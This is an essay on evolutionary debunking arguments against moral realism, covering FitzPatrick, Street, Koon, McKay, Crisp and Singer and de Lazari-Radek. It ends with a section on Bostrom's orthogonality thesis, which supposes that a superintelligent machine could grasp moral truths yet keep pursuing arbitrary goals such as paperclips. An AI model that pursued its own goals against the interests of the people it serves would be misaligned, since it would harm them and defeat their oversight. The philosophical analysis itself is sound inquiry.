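FitzPatrick comes closest to answering this question when he discusses Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They use evolution to debunk beliefs such as the view that we owe more to our families than to strangers, but they exempt their own utilitarian principle of impartial benevolence. FitzPatrick shows how someone could debunk that principle too. Early humans dealt mostly with members of their own small groups and had few chances to waste sympathy on outsiders, so a fairly indiscriminate sympathy might have evolved.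 Utilitarians would then merely have extended this sympathy to everyone by demanding consistency.

FitzPatrick thinks utilitarians could reasonably reply that, over centuries of reflection, people discovered good reasons to care about distant suffering and didn't merely make an evolved feeling consistent. He says the utilitarians' opponents can defend their own beliefs in the same way. He could also give this reply to McKay, but it doesn't explain how anyone recognizes a moral reason without relying on an intuition that evolution shaped, which is what McKay wants to know.

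### May we use our moral beliefs to defend them?

Koon imagines an alien species much like us, the Transarcturians, who believe they have an obligation to keep out of "forbidden zones". Visiting scientists find large deposits of lead there and work out that the zones once contained radioactive thorium. The radiation would have damaged the aliens' sperm and eggs, so selection probably favored those who felt they had to stay away. Alien philosophers debate whether everyone should minimize the total time spent in the zones or whether each individual has a duty not to enter. Koon thinks the Transarcturians should abandon these beliefs once they hear the explanation, and he asks why we should treat human morality differently.

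FitzPatrick could point to what seems an important difference in the reasons each side can give. When the scientists ask why nobody may enter the zones, an alien ambassador answers that the zones are forbidden. Someone who condemns human trafficking can cite the victims' suffering and the violation of their rights. But Koon would say that we see suffering as a reason only because of the moral sense whose reliability is in question.

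Koon bases this reply on an independence requirement from epistemology. When you get evidence that one of your faculties is unreliable, you can't rely on that faculty to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a coworker tells Alex that she has spiked his coffee with a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, he sees three geese. He can't cite the geese as proof that he isn't hallucinating. Koon thinks realists similarly cannot defend moral intuition by saying that suffering is obviously bad or that morality is obviously about cooperation.

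Koon admits that this requirement is the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks we should weigh all our evidence, including the beliefs under suspicion, and Koon has no decisive argument against him. Even without the requirement, evidence that we are unreliable can sometimes defeat our beliefs.

Koon also makes the debunker's job easier. FitzPatrick had objected that the science does not show that evolution influences all our moral beliefs. Koon replies that debunkers need to undermine only two basic assumptions of ethics: that other people's lives and interests have value, and that we sometimes ought to act against our own interests. If we hold these *only* because they made our ancestors better cooperators, we lose our justification for them and for every moral belief that depends on them.

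This improves on Street's argument because it does not require evolution to have shaped every moral belief. But it still depends on the claim that people hold these two assumptions only because selection favored them. FitzPatrick allows that an evolved feeling and a good reason can support the same belief, such as the belief that parents should care for their children. Evidence that selection favored the two assumptions therefore does not show that nobody has since found good reasons to accept them.

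Koon (2024) adds in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* that our starting points may be largely accidental. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6 percent of their genes, but chimpanzees are much more violent. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes this difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but didn't live on the bonobos' side. If such a small difference in circumstances can change behavior this much, humans could easily have evolved different moral instincts. This makes it riskier to trust those instincts without reflection, but it doesn't show that careful reasoning from different instincts would lead to equally different conclusions.

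### Starting points from culture or concepts

Shafer-Landau suggested in 2017 that realists could begin from beliefs that gave our ancestors no advantage, such as the belief that all people have equal moral worth. If natural selection didn't produce these beliefs, perhaps it didn't distort them either. McKay asks what produced them instead. Random genetic change would be no more likely to lead us to the truth than selection was.

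Culture is a more promising source. Marcus Arvan, for instance, argues that people worked out moral norms by reasoning about their own long-term interests and then taught those norms to their children. McKay replies that selection also acts on ideas. A belief can spread because of its effects, whether or not it is true. The belief that contraception is wrong leads to more births, so more children grow up with it. People who think it good to take vengeance on enemy tribes may wipe out tribes that disagree. Even the belief that everyone should have equal access to education may have spread partly because it made societies richer.

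FitzPatrick could say that he believes in equal access to education because of the reasons for it, regardless of what made the idea popular. McKay accepts that this may be so, but his question is about the intuitions people have before they start weighing reasons. He asks how their ancestors got the moral facts right, if people learned those intuitions from them.

McKay concludes that realists face a dilemma. If natural or cultural selection heavily shaped our moral intuitions, they probably do not track moral truth. If selection did not heavily shape them, they probably don't track moral truth either, because selection is what normally favors reliable ways of forming beliefs. An anonymous reviewer objected that selection never directly favored reading, writing or science, yet all three can lead us to truths. McKay answers that they are refined uses of more basic capacities, such as language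 and observation, that selection did make reliable. FitzPatrick also describes moral reasoning as a refined use of older capacities, so they disagree about whether the capacity for normative concepts was ever reliable. McKay is a theist and thinks God could have made this capacity reliable, perhaps by guiding evolution.

Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau proposed in 2014 that some moral claims, such as "cruelty is wrong", are true because of the concepts they contain. Anyone who fully understood the concepts could then know these claims without relying on moral intuition. McKay objects that we can know from the concept of a mermaid that any mermaid has a tail, but not that mermaids exist. Similarly, if being wrong is part of what "cruelty" means, we still need to know whether any real act is cruel in that sense. He adds that some philosophers who fully understand these concepts deny that anything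 is wrong.

### The comparison with mathematics

McKay answers FitzPatrick's comparison of morality with mathematics and science. An ancestor who could not count or notice what causes what would probably have died sooner and left fewer offspring. Selection therefore favored true basic beliefs about number, logic and cause, and people later built calculus and quantum physics on them. McKay accepts reasoning itself, but he thinks moral philosophers lack the sound starting points that mathematicians have.

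This answer is good for mathematics and physics but less convincing for metaphysical necessity, which FitzPatrick also mentions. It's hard to see how an accurate sense of whether water *had* to be H2O would have helped anyone find food. Debunkers also rely on philosophical claims about when evidence should make us give up a belief. Several critics, including Berker and Vavova, have argued that evolutionary debunking arguments would apply equally well to our beliefs about evidence, and therefore undermine themselves.

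Koon replies that we know very little about how our sense of good evidence evolved, so nobody can yet debunk it. He also argues that debunking it wouldn't save our moral beliefs from being debunked. Suppose Eric forms some new moral opinions and then learns that he has taken a drug that distorts all normative judgment, including judgments about evidence. He can no longer fully trust the principle that he should drop his new opinions, but that is hardly a reason to keep them. He should suspend judgment about all of it.

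Koon seems right about Eric. But Eric can read about the drug's effects on the bottle, whereas FitzPatrick denies that we have comparable evidence of a general distortion in our moral thinking. Koon also accepts that if debunking works against moral realism, we will probably have to give up realism about evidence too. This doesn't trouble Street, who thinks that norms of evidence also depend on us, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that some beliefs are unjustified no matter what people's attitudes are.

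In the Humanist article, Licon says that evolutionary origins undermine a belief only if we lack independent reason to trust the faculty that produced it. We have such reason to trust perception, because it helps us predict events and act successfully. Where we have none, he is willing to accept that debunking applies.

In a dissertation from Claremont Graduate University, Guzmán (2026) defends realism by arguing that debunkers must either give a principled reason for singling out morality or accept a self-defeating skepticism that extends to mathematics and logic. McKay's point about counting and causes is an attempt to give such a reason, and it looks like a good one for simple arithmetic. Guzmán's dilemma is harder to avoid for beliefs about what is possible or what counts as good evidence, because it is less obvious that getting these right would have helped our ancestors survive.

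## What other rational beings would come to value

In 1871 Charles Darwin wrote that another social animal that became as intelligent as humans would probably develop a conscience, but not necessarily one like ours. If people lived under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

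FitzPatrick quotes this passage in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and sets out the skeptical argument it suggests. Humans and rational bees would each have a moral outlook that suited their way of life and seemed natural to them, but there would be no obvious reason to think either outlook was a reliable guide to independent moral truths. One could reply that killing brothers is right for bees and wrong for us, but then moral truth would just be whatever helps a species spread its genes, which few people find plausible.

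FitzPatrick answers that the argument does not account for how intelligence would affect the bees' morality. Bees who never questioned tradition might well talk of sacred duties to kill. But he expects more reflective bees to ask whether they have good reason to do everything that evolution disposed them to do. They might notice that resisting certain impulses would make new goods possible in their lives. Their morality would then combine inherited feelings with rational judgment, and it might overlap significantly with ours.

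The bees probably would question their instincts, as people have. It is much harder to establish that their morality would overlap with ours, and FitzPatrick only says "perhaps". Bees who ask which goods are worth having will start from bee ideas about what is good, which is McKay's objection again. Street could also accept that there would be bee philosophers, since she agrees that reflection changes values, but she would expect them to arrive at a coherent morality that might differ greatly from any human one. FitzPatrick has more reason to hope for agreement, because he thinks there are moral truths for both species to discover.

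### Does reason favor impartial benevolence?

According to Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that Darwin's example of the bees might cast doubt on commonsense moral rules, but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) built on Sidgwick's ideas in an earlier article with the same title.

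Sidgwick ended his main work in despair because reason seemed to him to support two conflicting principles, that you should do what is best for yourself (rational egoism) and that you should give everyone's good equal weight (universal benevolence). De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that we can resolve the conflict by considering how evolution shaped our beliefs. We have the ability to reason because it helps creatures survive, but we can also use it to grasp necessary truths, including some that are of no use for survival. If universal benevolence is one of these truths, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, and our believing it would not be a coincidence. By contrast, natural selection easily explains why we favor ourselves and our families, which gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that we should.

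They cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence of convergence. Crisp objects that these traditions mostly base benevolence on roles or reciprocity, which is far from an impersonal concern for everyone. He adds that an egoist could cite the same traditions, since many hold that some self-love is reasonable.

Crisp also doubts that evolution favors egoism. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die for one brother but would for two brothers or eight cousins, because he shared half his genes with a brother and an eighth with a cousin. Selection would favor people who made such sacrifices, but a strict egoist who cared little for his relatives would refuse. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) accept that egoism differs from what selection favors, but reply that looking after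 yourself normally improves your chances of reproducing, whereas helping strangers at your own expense seldom does. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

FitzPatrick's more basic objection is that evolved sympathy could also explain away de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own principle. In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017), he says they are "playing with fire", because they count the mere possibility of an evolutionary explanation against a belief.

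Singer and de Lazari-Radek say they would not expect evolution to produce concern for outsiders who have nothing to offer in return. FitzPatrick doesn't show that it did, but he doesn't need to, because they have not shown that their own evolutionary story fully explains why people think they owe more to their families.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) makes a similar objection that does not rely on a speculative story about sympathy. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, we need further beliefs, for example that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If such explanations discredit favoring one's family, they also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. We would then know that everyone's good counts equally without having any reason to think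 that anything is good or bad for anyone.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already replied to this worry. They wrote that if evolution could debunk every theory of well-being, we could not prefer one theory because it alone escapes debunking. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great rather than keep arguing about why.

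Kahane's objection seems stronger, because it is hard to deny that selection helped make us averse to pain. Selective debunkers could use FitzPatrick's usual defense, that we may also have good reasons for a belief that selection helped produce, but their opponents could use it equally well. He therefore recommends giving up selective debunking.

There might still be some principle that any rational being would accept. Crisp imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings sacrifice value for no reason, and on the other, they are entirely unselfish. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. He also thinks no reasonable person can deny that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness rather than less. But this principle is weak, since rights, desert or loyalty to friends could outweigh that reason. Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend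 judgment about their own moral theories because equally capable philosophers disagree with them. Given this disagreement among humans, human philosophers seem unlikely to agree with rational bees on much more than the weak principle.

### The orthogonality thesis

Rational bees would at least have evolved in social groups, as we did. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers artificial minds, which need not share that history. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury and its offspring, or resented free-riders if it came from a social species. But he thinks an artificial intelligence need not care about any of these things for their own sake, and that its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

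Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

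Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He illustrates this with a character Derek Parfit invented, who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such a person could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

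John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), describes a "motivating belief objection" to the thesis. Suppose that certain true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and that more intelligent beings have more true beliefs. A superintelligent being would then have to have certain goals and could not have others. Danaher considers the objection particularly powerful in combination with moral realism, and it then depends on three claims:

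1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A highly intelligent system would learn them.
3. Knowing them would move the system to act on them.

If all three are true, a machine built to make paperclips might realize that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and change its goal.

FitzPatrick's 2015 paper is not about AI, so we have to infer how it bears on these claims. It might seem to help the objection a good deal, since he defends objective moral truths and thinks people can discover them by reasoning.

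### Are there moral truths for a machine to learn?

If Street is right that evaluative truth depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging, a paperclip maximizer could fail to discover that it ought to care about us, however carefully it reflected. Its values would have to cohere but would not have to resemble ours. FitzPatrick's reply to Street therefore removes one reason for rejecting the objection at the start.

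FitzPatrick's defense doesn't show that there are any objective moral truths, and he calls it "merely defensive" in his 2017 article. Someone who doubted realism because of moral disagreement, for example, would have no more reason than before to think that a machine could discover moral truths.

### Would an intelligent machine learn them?

FitzPatrick thinks that people grasp moral truths partly through general reasoning, which a highly intelligent machine would presumably have. In a 2017 article, he also suggests that humans became good at normative thinking because our ancestors needed to judge accurately which dwelling places, hunting partners and foods were good, and to conclude, for example, that they ought not to eat little brown mushrooms if they wanted to stay alive. On his account, people later extended this ability to questions about what it is to live well and be a good human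 being. A machine that plans well must also judge which means are good for its ends, so one could argue that it has the same ability to build on.

But the judgment about mushrooms depends on wanting to stay alive, whereas moral requirements are supposed to apply to people whatever they want. A machine could become very good at judging what serves its goals without ever asking whether it ought to have different ones. FitzPatrick expects rational bees to ask that question, but he seems to mean more by "rational" than Bostrom means by "intelligent". FitzPatrick gives no argument that a being skilled enough at planning must begin to question its goals.

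He also says that our moral beliefs draw on "cognitive and emotional faculties" that people have trained within traditions of moral inquiry. If people learn what is bad about humiliation partly by suffering it, a machine without emotions might never fully understand what is bad about it. FitzPatrick doesn't say whether a different kind of mind could learn the same truths without emotion. But his account fits well with one of Bostrom's replies to moral realists. Bostrom says that even if every fully rational agent would comprehend the moral facts, a system could be superb at planning and still lack some faculty needed to comprehend them.

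De Lazari-Radek and Singer are more useful to the objector, because they think we can grasp universal benevolence by reason and that rational beings should converge on it. But the objection then depends on their claim that reason can establish a substantial moral principle, which many philosophers reject.

### Would knowing them change what it does?

The objection also depends on some link between moral knowledge and action. One candidate is motivational internalism, the view that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If internalism is false, a machine could know that it ought to stop making paperclips and carry on anyway.

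FitzPatrick probably does not want to supply this link. The subtitle of his 2004 paper in *Mind*, "Normative Relevance Without Motivational Internalism", suggests that he thinks a fact can bear on what you ought to do without motivating you. His university web page also says that he wants to defend an external reasons theory, on which you can have a reason to do something even if it would serve none of your desires. Neither source settles whether someone who sincerely *judges* that an act is right must be at all motivated to do it, but they don't help the objector.

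FitzPatrick's remarks about evolution leave the link between recognizing a reason and being moved by it equally open. He says that good reasons "ought to motivate" even parents without the usual feelings, which is compatible with some parents remaining unmoved. He also describes someone who helps a needy stranger partly because she recognizes that she has good reason to. So he thinks recognizing a reason can move people, but this doesn't mean it would move every possible mind.

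In his encyclopedia entry, FitzPatrick mentions one way moral judgments might have a special connection to motivation. David Copp has suggested that they carry a "conventional implicature" of motivational commitment, which means that someone who calls an act wrong conveys, by the conventions of language, that she is committed to avoiding it. This would not help the objector much, because a machine could apparently know that torture is wrong without having the commitment. Saying so in the usual words would merely mislead people about its motivation.

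Singer and de Lazari-Radek also don't show that a being that recognizes a moral truth will be motivated by it. They follow Parfit in distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favor of an act, from motivating reasons, which require a desire. They could therefore think that a superintelligence would recognize the truth of universal benevolence but deny that this would be enough to make it benevolent.

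Even if internalism were true, it would not be enough to support the objection. Internalism guarantees only *some* motivation, and Bostrom points out that an agent's other desires might override it. A machine might have a slight desire to help people and a much stronger desire to make paperclips. Bostrom also mentions that a system might be so alien in design that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires, in which case a theory about how human beliefs motivate might not apply to it.

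A realist could insist that a being that ignores moral reasons is not fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because his thesis is about intelligence in the narrower sense. A machine could be less than fully rational and still be powerful enough to greatly affect the world.
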